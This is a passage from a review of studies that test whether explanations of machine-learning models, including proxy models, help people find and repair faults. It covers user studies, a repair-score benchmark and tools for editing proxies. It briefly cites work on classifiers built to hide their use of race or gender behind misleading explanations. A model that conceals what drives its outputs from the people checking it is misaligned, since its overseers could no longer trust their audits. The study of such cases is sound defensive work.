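Readable models can still help with debugging. The researchers themselves used the weights to see that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they chose apartments that would expose this fault. They say this would have been harder with a black box. The participants could also see the weight on bathrooms, but their job was to price apartments. The researchers also caution in the published paper that people who correct a wrong price don't necessarily understand why the model got it wrong.

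How much attention people pay to an explanation depends on the task. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a simplified task with a real one. (A "proxy task" here is a simplified task, unrelated to proxy models.) Participants looked at photos of meals while a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. One type of explanation showed four similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised.

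In the simplified task, 183 people predicted the AI's answer, and they were right 64% of the time whether the explanation showed similar meals or listed ingredients. In the real task, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves. They were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its answers alone, and 74% with answers and explanations. When the AI was wrong, people were right 63% of the time with similar meals but only 48% with ingredient lists, a difference that did not appear in the simplified task.

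People's preferences were no better a guide. In the real task, 63% preferred the ingredient lists, which were worse for catching errors. In the prediction task, 62% preferred the similar meals. A designer who relied on ratings from the prediction task would have made the better choice, but only by luck. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

They suspect that people making real decisions save effort by not studying the explanation, whereas a prediction task forces them to study it. In a small follow-up, 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, and most preferred the similar meals, as people had in the prediction task. Having to talk may have made them pay more attention.

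### Ratings of helpfulness

A newer experiment also separates how helpful people find an explanation from how well they judge answers with it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited five groups of 25 high-school graduates and showed each person eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. The problems were too hard for most participants to solve. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

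| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgments | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | n/a |
| The model's reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

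According to the abstract, reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept more answers whether or not they are correct. The table only partly supports this. People who saw the model's reasoning accepted more correct answers but no more wrong ones. False trust, which the paper measures as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest (47.3%) when people saw no explanation. With about 200 judgments per group, differences of less than about ten points could easily be due to chance, so the apparent advantage of two-sided arguments would need a larger study to confirm.

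People rated the one-sided argument most helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, although a different model had written it afterwards. When they rated the model's actual reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 35.6% and 66.7% when they rated it unhelpful. A helpful rating seems to have meant mostly that they found the reasoning convincing. The two-sided arguments were an exception, since people judged more of the answers correctly when they rated the arguments helpful (64.0%) than when they didn't (50.9%).

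The participants judged whether individual answers were right, so the study provides little evidence about whether people can find a fault in a model. But it is a good reason not to accept "users found the proxy helpful" as evidence that they can debug with it.

### Naming the cause

Naming the cause is the closest of the four tasks to debugging. One version gives people a list to check. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) reports six sessions in which computer-science students looked at the concepts an image model used and marked the ones that shouldn't matter. This is easier than much real debugging, because people only have to recognise the fault on a list.

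People who can predict a model don't always know how it works. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people line charts that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. Highlights marked the part of each chart that supposedly determined the AI's answer. They overlapped with the part that actually determined it by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the participant's group. After 20 training charts, participants predicted the AI's answers for 20 more.

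Some participants predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked which one the AI had used. They may have found a different rule that gave the same answers on these charts, much as a proxy can use the ward in place of the tag. A study that measured only their predictions would have counted them as understanding the AI.

Predictions were worse at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%, but Baer and colleagues couldn't tell whether they were also worse at 85%. Even with perfect highlights, only some people did much better than chance. Small improvements in an explanation's accuracy may therefore make little difference to its users, although this experiment tested highlights, not proxies.

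*How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2022) reports the most realistic test of diagnosis. In one-hour sessions, 18 machine-learning practitioners each took over an image classifier for ten bird species that an intern had supposedly left behind. The researchers had planted several faults. Every training photo of a gila woodpecker contained a cactus, and no photo of another species did. The classifier had also learned to recognise pine grosbeaks by their red colour, so it failed on the females, which are yellow. It identified hooded mergansers correctly, but by the water in the photo rather than by the bird.

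Practitioners could look at heat maps of individual photos and at tables showing how often features such as "cactus" appeared with each predicted species. Software built the tables from crowdworkers' labels of what the heat maps highlighted. The tables give an overview similar to that of a global proxy's weights, though they aren't a proxy themselves.

Participants scored one point for identifying a fault and suggesting a sensible repair, or half a point for the fault alone. They averaged 3.5, and some experienced participants reached 7. About two-thirds of the 18 found faults. Five used the overall tables to quickly spot suspicious features such as cactus and water. The heat maps were better for finding rare errors, such as a single goldfinch that the classifier misclassified as a grosbeak because the photo's brightness made it look red.

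The results are encouraging, but they don't show how much the explanations helped, because no group worked without them. After letting participants explore freely, the researchers also discussed four particular failures with each of them, which is help a developer wouldn't have. Participants thought aloud too, which may have made them study the explanations more closely, as Buçinca and colleagues suspected in their own follow-up.

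Participants concentrated on errors they could see and rarely considered that a correct answer could rest on a bad feature, unless the researchers prompted them or they came across one by chance. Some assumed that whatever the heat map highlighted in a correctly classified photo must be a legitimate feature. One decided after a few images that the classifier relied too much on colour, then looked for confirmation instead of other faults. Inexperienced participants who found one fault or none didn't know where to start. Three of the most experienced participants found fewer than two faults because they didn't want to debug by looking at features. Balayn and colleagues left these three out of the plots.

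A similar experiment with a real proxy would give people a model with planted flaws and count how many they could name with and without the proxy. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (Liu and Yang, 2026) is the closest recent experiment, but it used an AI auditor instead of people. The auditor wrote its own readable proxies and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, though many of its other reports failed a check against the model. Its proxies had a median of 128 terms, about three times as many as the word list that helped Arora's participants.

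## Scoring an explanation by the repaired model

A person who blames the tag for the hospital model's errors has found the fault but hasn't fixed it. In the strictest test of an explanation, experimenters give people a faulty model and an explanation, let them change the model or its training data, and measure how well the repaired model does on held-out data free of the fault. They find the explanation's uplift by comparing these results with those of a second group that had the same model and tools but no explanation.

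This outcome doesn't depend on how much people like an explanation, and it lets us compare decision trees, heat maps and word lists on the same scale. But a repair takes more than a correct diagnosis. Someone might find the tag but lack the skill, data or computing time to fix the model. Or they might delete the tag from the records and retrain, and the new model might use the ward instead. A score based only on the repaired model would count either failure against the explanation.

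To separate finding a fault from fixing it, experimenters can ask people to write down what they think the fault is before they start the repair. They can also tell a third group what the fault is. If that group also fails to fix the model, the obstacle is the repair itself, and a better explanation probably wouldn't have helped.

### Test data without the fault

Repairing a model can lower its score on the original test while making it more accurate on new data. Ribeiro and colleagues took the newsgroup classifier that relied on words such as "Posting", removed many of the words that wouldn't generalise, and retrained it. Its score on held-out posts fell from 94.0% to 88.6%. They then collected 819 web pages about Christianity and 819 about atheism, which had no newsgroup headers. The original classifier got 57.3% of these pages right, not far above chance, and the cleaned one got 69.0%.

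The crowdworkers who deleted words in the experiment described earlier started from the original classifier. They knew something about religion but nothing about machine learning, and they didn't know the web pages existed, so they couldn't tune their choices to the test. Ten people took part in the first round. The team retrained one classifier per person, showed each new classifier to five more people, and then repeated the step, producing 10 classifiers, then 50, then 250. Each round took a person 3.6 minutes on average, so a finished classifier needed about 11 minutes of human work.

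Over the rounds, average accuracy on the web pages rose and the classifiers became more alike. The paper plots these accuracies without listing them, so the hand-cleaned classifier's 69.0% is the closest exact figure for the accuracy that deleting words can achieve. People produced better classifiers when software picked posts whose explanations covered many of the classifier's important words than when it picked posts at random. They also deleted more words, about 200 compared with 157.

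A serious gap in the experiment is that no group worked without explanations. Words like "Posting" and "Host" are visible in the raw posts, and people who saw a plain list of the most common words in each class might have deleted these words just as fast. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study whose participants looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the newsgroup data and still missed its serious problems. That suggests the explanations helped, but the earlier study used a different task.

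### What to record besides accuracy

A single accuracy figure can also hide what a repair did. Suppose two people repair the hospital model, and the experimenters test both repairs on 1,000 records, 40 of which have the tag and originally got the wrong label.

| | Tagged records corrected | Other records newly wrong | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair A | 40 of 40 | 30 of 960 | +1 point |
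| Repair B | 10 of 40 | 0 of 960 | +1 point |

Repair A removed the fault but made the model worse on other cases, while repair B barely reduced the fault. Experimenters should therefore report the gain on affected cases separately from the loss on all other cases.

Experimenters should also record how long each person took and how many attempts they made. Someone who can retrain the model and see a new score after every change may get a good result by trial and error. If one person makes a single well-aimed change and another tries thirty, their final models may do equally well, but only the first result suggests that the explanation helped find the problem. Experimenters should keep the final test data hidden until people submit their repairs. Otherwise, the best of thirty attempts will look better than it is, because its score will be partly due to luck.

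### The same diagnosis with different repairs

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* shows how much the result depends on the repair method. A concept bottleneck model scores an image on a set of readable concepts, such as "hooked beak" or "forest", and then predicts the label from those scores alone. Unlike the rules in a proxy, the concepts are part of the model, so deleting one changes its predictions.

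The six computer-science students in this study each reviewed two kinds of model on two datasets. One kind used 100 to 200 image patches as concepts, and the other used roughly 10 to 30 concepts expressed in words. In the bird dataset, 95% of landbirds appeared against land and 95% of waterbirds against water, so a model could do well by using the background. In the dataset of cats and dogs, the shortcut was whether the photo showed an indoor or outdoor scene.

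A model can achieve high overall accuracy by relying on the shortcut, so the researchers reported accuracy on the worst group. For birds, this is the combination of bird and background on which the model is least accurate, such as waterbirds on land.

The researchers then used the students' marks in several ways. They either deleted the marked concepts and did nothing else, deleted them and retrained the model as usual, or applied their own method, CBDebug. The table shows average worst-group accuracy.

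| Concepts and dataset | Original | Delete | Delete and retrain | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches, birds | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| Patches, cats and dogs | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| Words, birds | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |
| Words, cats and dogs | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 89.3% |

CBDebug uses the marks to change how much each training image counts. It scores every image on the unwanted concepts and pairs those scores with the image's label. It then shuffles the labels to make a second set of pairs, in which background and bird no longer go together, and trains a classifier to tell real pairs from shuffled ones. If η is the estimated probability that an image's pair came from the shuffled set, then

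weight = η / (1 − η)

Images of waterbirds on land are rare in the real data and much more common after shuffling, so they get high weights. For one student's marks, their average weight was 7.1, compared with 0.6 for images of waterbirds on water. CBDebug also mixes unwanted concepts into some low-weight images, for example by blending bamboo into a picture of a waterbird on water, and then retrains the model.

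With the word concepts on birds, the same marks from the same students led to 13.9% when the software only deleted concepts and 51.9% when it used CBDebug. An experimenter who tried only deletion would have concluded that showing people the concepts did harm, while one who used CBDebug would have concluded that it helped. The researchers suspect that deletion hurt this model because it had few concepts and relied on the shortcut rather than the useful ones. Another weakness of ordinary retraining is that the model can replace the deleted concepts with similar ones. The original bird model relied on "lake" and "forest", among other concepts, and after deletion and ordinary retraining its top concepts included "water" and "bamboo".

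These figures are rough. The 51.9% is an average over six sessions, with a standard deviation of 16 points. The average agreement between two students' marks on the same bird model was 97.9% for patches but only 51.4% for words. The students also knew from the instructions that the models relied on shortcuts, with wolves and snow as an example, so the results are weak evidence of whether people would have noticed a fault on their own.

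A repair that helps the worst group can make the model less accurate on other cases. In a further test on photos of faces, a language model, instead of the students, marked the unwanted concepts. CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. Whether that is a good repair depends on how much the errors in each group matter.

### A score between broken and clean

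Gains in accuracy are hard to compare across faults. Ten points might undo all the damage from one fault and a fifth of the damage from another. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose a score that allows for this. Their planned benchmark, EvalXRL, is for reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The experimenters break an agent on purpose, and a coder tries to repair it with the help of one explanation method. Then

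repair score = (after − broken) / (clean − broken)

where "after" is the repaired agent's performance, "broken" is its performance before the repair, and "clean" is the performance of an agent that never had the fault. Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1.

Suppose the broken agent earns 20 points, a clean one earns 100, and the repaired one earns 68. The repair recovers 48 of the 80 lost points, so the repair score is 0.6. A coder working without an explanation gets the agent to 60 points, a score of 0.5. The explanation's uplift is therefore 0.1, which Rachum and colleagues would report as a method's main result. The 0.6 alone would mostly reflect the coder's skill.

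Rachum and colleagues also plan to include a "cheat oracle", a coder who gets a plain description of the fault. If this coder reaches 84 points, or 0.8, the remaining 0.2 is probably due to the difficulty of making the repair rather than finding the fault. Knowing the fault raises the score by 0.3 over working unaided, and the explanation provides a third of that gain. They don't treat the oracle as a strict limit, because a good explanation might include details that help with the repair but are missing from a short description.

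The coder is a language model by default, though a person could take its place. It can read the agent's source code, run experiments, retrain the agent and use the explanation method repeatedly, changing the method's settings to test new ideas. Scoring runs on a separate machine image that the coder can't alter, and neither the coder nor the scorer has internet access. Rachum and colleagues chose an AI coder because it costs far less than recruiting people and because AI increasingly does this kind of work. They would treat the results as a filter for explanation methods until they had compared the AI's verdicts with those of about 12 human engineers.

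The planned faults include a treasure-hunting agent that gives too little weight to future rewards and settles for small treasures nearby, a cooling system whose temperature sensor reads 5°C too high, and another cooling system trained on summer weather and then used in winter. The methods to be tested include a global proxy, a readable decision tree trained to imitate the agent. Testing the tree may have to wait, since the first round will cover only three or four other methods.

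Rachum and colleagues published EvalXRL before they had results, and they describe a pilot as the immediate next step. They hypothesize that at least one explanation method will make repairs worse for at least one fault. An explanation can describe a symptom accurately and still lead a coder away from the cause. For example, it might correctly show that the cooling agent responds strongly to temperature, and the coder could then weaken that response when the real problem is the sensor.

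Limiting the score to between 0 and 1 would hide this kind of harm. If a coder's changes lower the agent from 20 points to 12, the formula gives −0.1, but the reported score would be 0, the same as for a coder who changed nothing. The limit would also distort averages. Two repairs that score 0.4 and −0.4 average 0, but they would average 0.2 if the −0.4 were reported as 0. Rachum and colleagues therefore plan to also report the unlimited score and use it to test whether explanations do harm.

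The formula is also unreliable for small faults. If the broken agent earns 95 points and the clean one 100, a random variation of two points moves the score by 0.4. Rachum and colleagues plan at least six runs for each combination of method and fault, which may not be enough for faults this small. Experimenters will be tempted to choose faults that do a lot of damage, which are also the easiest to notice.

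Some of the planned faults may also be too easy because a good coder might spot them in the source code. The treasure-hunting agent's fault, for example, is a setting of 0.3 where 0.99 would be normal. Rachum and colleagues say that diagnosing their faults takes more than reading code. If they are wrong, coders without an explanation will already score close to the oracle, and no method will have room to show an uplift.

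### Explaining a cheap model to repair prompts for an expensive one

People who use a language model through a company's servers can't retrain it, but they can change their prompts. Prompts often include worked examples, and bad examples lower accuracy. A method like LIME can score how much each example helps or hurts, but a single explanation takes about 1,000 runs of the model. In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) estimate that explaining GPT-4o's outputs for 50 inputs would cost over $100, which could be more than the repair would save.

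They therefore explain a much cheaper language model and apply the result to GPT-4o. The cheap model is a proxy only in a loose sense, because nobody trained it on GPT-4o's outputs and nobody can read it directly. Liu and colleagues rely on the tendency of language models to respond to similar inputs in similar ways, and they check this before using an explanation:

1. For each task, they take up to 50 inputs on which the two models give the same answer. The cheap model passes if its explanations predict GPT-4o's answers to altered versions of those inputs at least 90% as well as GPT-4o's own explanations do.
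2. For each new input, they use the cheap explanation only if both models give the same answer. Otherwise they pay for a GPT-4o explanation.

This procedure cut the cost of explaining GPT-4o by an average of 90.5%. The paper's headline figure of "over 90% fidelity" is relative to GPT-4o's own explanations, which are also imperfect. On high-school and other exam questions, explanations of a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, predicted GPT-4o's answers 80.8% of the time, compared with 88.0% for GPT-4o's own explanations.

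On chemistry questions, Qwen's explanations predicted GPT-4o's answers 58.6% of the time overall and 73.4% of the time when the two models had given the same answer to the original question, so the check on each input matters a lot. But someone debugging GPT-4o may care most about errors that Qwen, the cheaper model, doesn't share, and the procedure offers no savings on those.

Liu and colleagues then tested the explanations on two repairs. For the first, they added harmful examples to prompts until GPT-4o's accuracy fell below 80%. Software then removed every example with a negative score in the explanation. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy afterwards.

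| How the software chose examples to remove | Film-review sentiment | Sentence completion | Everyday physical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 87.1% | 88.4% | 79.6% |
| Explanations of a cheap model | 94.0% | 93.5% | 90.7% |
| Explanations of GPT-4o | 94.2% | 93.7% | 91.5% |

The cheap explanations worked almost as well as the expensive ones. Random deletion also recovered at least 7 points on the first two tasks, so a study without that baseline would have overstated how much the explanations helped. A tougher baseline would be to ask the cheap model directly whether each example looks wrong, which would need far fewer runs than LIME.

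The other repair was to shorten prompts. Software removed the least important examples for as long as GPT-4o kept at least 90% of its original performance. Across eight sets of questions, it could remove an average of 60% of the examples using GPT-4o's own explanations, 55% using the cheap ones and 46% by deleting at random. Liu and colleagues report that the cheap explanations achieved 91.3% of what GPT-4o's did, but random deletion achieved about three-quarters. The cheap explanations' improvement over random deletion was about 65% of the improvement from GPT-4o's. That is still a good result for about a tenth of the cost, but the paper describes the compression as "without performance loss" even though the procedure allows a loss of up to 10%.

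### Repairs without understanding

The software improved these prompts by deleting examples according to their scores, and no person read an explanation. The scores therefore contain information useful for a repair, but a person looking at them might not have been able to say what was wrong with the prompt.

Some repairs use neither an explanation nor human feedback. The CBDebug experiments included one such method, Learning from Failure (2020), which trains a deliberately biased model and gives more weight to the examples it gets wrong. It raised worst-group accuracy for the patch-based models from 71.9% to 75.4% on birds and from 52.4% to 56.0% on cats and dogs, slightly better in both cases than deleting the concepts the students had marked. CBDebug reached 79.4% on birds and 57.3% on cats and dogs, which put it ahead of Learning from Failure by 4.0 and 1.3 points. The 1.3-point lead is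 well within the variation between sessions. Another automatic method, Just Train Twice, brought no improvement, so a study with only that baseline would have made the students' feedback look more valuable.

A repair can also succeed because someone knows about the task rather than the model. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, marked unwanted word concepts from their names and a one-line description of the task. CBDebug reached 58.3% on birds with GPT-3.5's marks and 51.9% with the students' marks. On cats and dogs, it reached 87.5% and 89.3% respectively. Anyone who knows that a forest isn't part of a bird can mark "forest" as irrelevant without knowing how the classifier uses it. The explanation still supplied the list of concepts to judge, but the judgements came from general knowledge.

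Rachum and colleagues accept this limitation. They won't ask the coder to state the cause as part of the score, because they expect such judgements to be subjective and unreliable, and they acknowledge that a method might raise the repair score without helping the coder understand the fault. That may be fine if the only goal is a working model, but it matters more when the fault could come back in another form. A hospital that knows its model relied on an administrative tag can look for similar tags in next year's records, but it wouldn't know what to look for if it had just tried thirty versions and kept the best one.

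Experimenters could test for this by having people predict, before they see any results, which cases the repaired model will label differently. Someone who has found the tag should pick out the tagged patients. Experimenters could also give people a second model with a related fault and no explanation, and see whether those who used an explanation to repair the first model find the new fault faster.

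Some participants should get a model with no fault. If an explanation leads them to "repair" it anyway, the evaluation should count the damage, just as a test of whether explanations reveal a fault should count false alarms. The repair score is undefined in this case because it divides by the difference in performance between the clean and broken models, which is zero. The experimenters would have to report the loss in performance directly.

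## Whether a proxy should respond to user feedback

Suppose someone reading a tree proxy of the hospital model finds the rule "tagged patients are high-risk". They know that the tag is purely administrative, so they delete the rule. Software could handle the deletion in four ways:

- It could keep the rule, because the model still follows it, and only let the user change which parts of the model's behaviour the proxy shows.
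- It could remove the rule from the proxy and leave the model alone.
- It could change the model and then fit a new proxy to it.
- It could put the edited proxy into service and retire the model.

Proxy B from the earlier example shows how much the choice matters. It matched the model on all 40 tagged records and on 860 of the other 960. Suppose that deleting the rule makes the proxy label the tagged patients low-risk, and that a successful repair makes the model do the same without changing its other predictions. Suppose also that a new proxy would fit the repaired model as well as the old proxy fitted the old model.

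| What the software does | Model in use afterwards | Proxy's agreement with the old model | Proxy's agreement with the model in use | Tagged patients still mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the rule and changes only the view | Old model | 90% | 90% | 40 |
| Edits only the proxy | Old model | 86% | 86% | 40 |
| Changes the model and refits the proxy | Repaired model | 86% | 90% | 0 |
| Replaces the model with the edited proxy | Edited proxy | 86% | 100% | 0 |

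The proxies in the last three rows could be the same tree. That tree describes the model fairly well if someone has repaired the model, but otherwise it hides the fault. Agreement with the old model is 86% in both cases, so it can't show whether anyone has repaired the model.

### Choosing what the proxy shows

MUSE, a tool that Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019) present in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*, lets users choose the view and nothing else. A doctor might want to know how a depression model treats smokers and people who exercise. The doctor names those two features, and MUSE produces rules grouped by them. It works in four steps:

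1. The model labels every record in a dataset.
2. Software lists the combinations of conditions that hold for at least 1% of the records, such as "female and over 50".
3. A search picks outer conditions, which define a group of patients, and inner rules, which describe what the model predicts within that group.
4. If the user has named any features, the outer conditions can use only those.

The search favours short rules that cover most patients, rarely overlap and seldom disagree with the model. It measures disagreement as

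disagreement = sum over all rules of (cases that fit the rule but get a different label from the model)

The user's choice of features doesn't affect the labels in this formula, so the search still penalises any rule that contradicts the model. A doctor who named the tag would see one set of rules for tagged patients and another for everyone else. The tag is common enough to get onto the list, since 4% of patients have it, but the doctor would have to think of naming it. Restricting the outer conditions may also lower agreement, and the paper doesn't compare MUSE's agreement with and without a user's choice.

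In the user study, 33 people each saw one of three kinds of rule set for a neural network and answered five questions about it. Those who saw MUSE's rules got 94.5% right and took 160 seconds per question. A separate group of 11 saw rules regrouped around the features in each question, and they got 98.3% right in 78 seconds. With about 55 answers in each group, the accuracy gap is about two answers, so the time saved is more convincing evidence that regrouping helps.

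The researchers marked the answers against the rules, so the study shows that people could read the rules but not that the rules described the network correctly. MUSE's rules agreed with the network on about 80% of cases when they averaged ten conditions each. An earlier preprint, *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2017), gives about 85%.

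### Editing the proxy alone

*InterVLS* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023) lets users change the proxy. The original model, Q2L, identifies which of 20 kinds of object appear in a photo. Software scores each photo for 584 named concepts, such as "television stand" and "fur". For each kind of object, a linear proxy learns to reproduce Q2L's output from these scores, giving every concept a weight.

Users click to like or dislike a concept. The software then trains the proxy again within these limits:

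liked concept: new weight ≥ 1.1 × original weight

disliked concept: new weight ≤ 0.9 × original weight

In one example, an engineer notices that the proxy for TV monitors gives "television stand" a weight of only 0.115. He likes the concept, which sets a minimum weight of about 0.127, and also likes "tv monitor", "television" and "crt screen". The proxy's average precision, which measures how well it ranks photos with a monitor above photos without one, rises by 1.51 points. But the proxy now wrongly detects monitors in more photos, so he dislikes "bookcase" and "mezzanine", which adds another 0.50 points. According to the paper, the proxy starts about 2 points behind Q2L and finishes 0.59 points ahead, but the two gains would only bring it about level.

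The limits also make sense only for positive weights. If a concept starts at −0.2, liking it sets a minimum of −0.22, so its weight can still fall.

Ten computer-science students tried to make the proxy outperform Q2L on bicycles and TV monitors. All of them succeeded, in an average of seven minutes for bicycles and four for monitors. This is a good result for someone who wants a small, readable classifier, but it is much less useful for debugging Q2L. The proxy can beat Q2L only by giving different outputs, and no step in the process changes Q2L, although the paper describes the process as improving the model.

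*DeforestVis* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues, 2023) builds proxies from decision stumps, which are trees with only one question. Each stump gets a weighted vote. The tool makes 50 proxies of increasing size, and the user picks one that is small enough to read and agrees closely enough with the model. On breast-cancer records, a proxy with eleven stumps matched all the model's answers, and one with three stumps matched over 97%.

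The user can then move a stump's threshold. In the three-stump proxy, one stump voted "benign" if a score for cell shape was below 0.15. Most tumours with scores between 0.2 and 0.25 were benign, so the user raised the threshold to 0.25. The tool showed which training cases moved to the other side of the threshold.

The user based this edit on the true diagnoses, so it may make the proxy a better classifier, but it is not evidence that the model uses a threshold of 0.25. The paper says in one passage that users can fine-tune the original model's decisions through the proxy. It later says that the tool cannot do this, and calls carrying edits back to the model a "generally unaddressed" challenge.

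This gap could be dangerous. Suppose an analyst deletes the tag rule and passes the edited tree to a colleague. The colleague sees a sensible tree with 86% agreement, has no reason to suspect the tag, and approves the model, which still labels every tagged patient high-risk. A careful user trying to help would have accidentally created the kind of misleading proxy that Lakkaraju and Bastani designed on purpose.

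A tool could reduce this risk by labelling the edited proxy as a proposal and keeping the original on screen. It could also list the cases on which the two proxies differ. For the deleted tag rule, the list would contain the 40 tagged patients, which would help whoever repairs the model.

### Passing the edit to the model

Researchers had worked on this problem before DeforestVis. In *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) list methods that use corrected explanations or edited rules to change a model's behaviour. Some change the training data, some add a penalty during training, and others adjust a trained model's inputs or outputs.

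EluciDebug, an early system, sorted emails with a model simple enough for people to read, so it didn't need a proxy. Users could directly raise or lower the weight of a word. When users edit a proxy instead, the software has to translate the edit into a change to the predictive model.

One way is to add counterexamples to the training data. Daly, Mattetti and colleagues (2022), in *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations*, describe a version by Teso and Kersting. For the hospital model, it would work like this:

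1. Software picks a patient and shows the user the model's prediction with a LIME explanation.
2. If the prediction is wrong, the user corrects the label.
3. If the prediction is right but the explanation relies on the tag, the user marks the tag as irrelevant.
4. Software copies the patient's record several times, changes the tag at random and keeps the correct label.
5. The hospital retrains the model with the copies included.

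The copies weaken the link between the tag and the label, so the model has less reason to use the tag. The alternative is to penalise the model for using it:

training loss = prediction error + λ × reliance on the inputs the user marked

Reliance could be measured by how much the model's output changes when the tag changes. If the penalty's weight λ is too small, the model will keep using the tag, and if it is too large, the model may lose accuracy elsewhere. Adding counterexamples requires only the ability to retrain the model, while a penalty requires control over how training works.

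With either method, the model may switch from the tag to the ward, and the user would have to notice this and mark the ward too.

### Adding rules on top of a model

Daly and colleagues avoid retraining by adding a layer of user rules on top of the model. In their example, a bank has changed its age requirement for loan applicants with a certain income and education from over 30 to over 26. The model learned from old decisions, so it still rejects people between those ages. A user changes "age > 30" to "age > 26" in the explanation, and the software stores the old rule, the new rule and a way of converting between them.

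Suppose a 28-year-old now applies and the model rejects the application. The software changes the applicant's age to 31 and runs the model again. If the model now approves the loan, the applicant gets it. If the model rejects it again and the bank has chosen a "soft constraint", the rejection stands. Under a "hard constraint", the user's rule overrides the rejection.

The soft version has an advantage over a simple rule that approves everyone over 26. The model can still reject an applicant with a bad credit record, as it would reject a 31-year-old with the same record. The user corrects one condition and doesn't have to write rules for everything else.

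Daly and colleagues tested the layer on four public datasets, using rules learned from the data to simulate a user. Between retrainings, the soft version improved on the model alone. It usually did better than the hard version too, except on tic-tac-toe, where simple rules determine the right answer. When the model had seen only 2% of the data, the soft version soon fell behind a model that the team kept retraining on new labels, while the hard version did better than both. These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the simulated user's rules were learned from all the data, including the test cases.

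A layer of rules fixes the system's answers but leaves the fault in the model. If another hospital took the model without the layer, the tag would affect predictions again. Anyone making a new proxy must also decide whether it should imitate the model alone or the model plus the layer. Both proxies would be accurate, but only the first would still contain the tag rule, so the label on the proxy should say which one it describes.

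### Turning an edited tree into a new network

*Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes CoExplain, the closest attempt so far at carrying a user's edits to a proxy back to the model. CoExplain fits a decision tree to a neural network's outputs. The user edits the tree, and the software converts the edited tree into a new neural network with the same structure.

Each question in the tree becomes a pair of units in the network, one for "yes" and one for "no". Another unit combines the conditions along a path. If p and q are 1 when their conditions hold and 0 when they don't, the unit computes

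p and q = max(0, p + q − 1)

This gives 1 only if both conditions hold. The output for each class is the sum of the paths that lead to it, capped at 1. The network uses smooth curves instead of sharp thresholds so that it can learn from data. Its output may therefore differ slightly from the tree's near a threshold.

The user can then ask the software to improve the new network by training it on data. The training can adjust only the thresholds or reorganise the whole structure. It penalises the network for moving too far from the user's tree, and the user sets the size of the penalty. The software then fits a new tree to the trained network and shows it to the user.

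CoExplain therefore carries the edit into a new neural network rather than the original one, so it is partly a way of replacing the model. When the software builds the new network, it loses anything the original had learned that the tree left out, though further training may recover some of it.

Chen and colleagues tested CoExplain with 43 people, using datasets for predicting incomes, house prices and heart disease. They split each dataset into two parts with different patterns. They trained the original network on one part and gave participants a guideline rule based on the other, so that the guideline and the network would disagree. One group could only read the tree, another could edit it by hand, and a third could edit it with CoExplain's help.

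| Average result | Read only | Edit by hand | Edit with CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on data like the network's original training data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Accuracy on data that fit the guideline | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Changes needed to turn the final tree into the guideline | 13.7 | 3.1 | 6.6 |
| Editing time | n/a | 7.2 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

The edits changed the system in the intended direction, but they also lowered accuracy on the original kind of data, by 19 points with manual editing and by 9 with CoExplain's help. Whether this is a good trade depends on which data the system will be used on. The gains on the guideline data are also uncertain, because they varied a lot between tasks and the overall difference between the three groups was not statistically significant. Participants also started from the guideline, so some could have scored well by copying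 it.

People who edited the tree also predicted the system's answers better. When they could see the tree, they were right 87% to 94% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 62% to 77% for people who could only read it. Chen and colleagues attribute this to active learning. But the editors were predicting a system built from their own rules. One said, "I know the rule well because I created it." The result therefore doesn't show that editing a proxy helps people understand the original model.

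### Training a model to produce the right explanation

*XAI-Refine* (2026), which concerns models that estimate a person's age from brain data, checks whether a revised explanation has become true of the model. Software retrains the model to predict as well as possible, on the condition that its explanation ends up close to the revised one:

minimise prediction error, subject to distance(new explanation, revised explanation) ≤ ε

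The software measures the new explanation on the retrained model, using the same procedure as before. A smaller ε makes the model follow the revision more closely.

Training a model to produce a particular explanation is much better than editing a proxy and hoping that the model will change too. But the trained model might give the right explanation and still have the fault. Slack and colleagues deliberately built classifiers whose explanations hid their use of race or gender, and training under a constraint could accidentally have a similar effect. Someone should therefore check the result with a test not used in training, such as adding the tag to new records.

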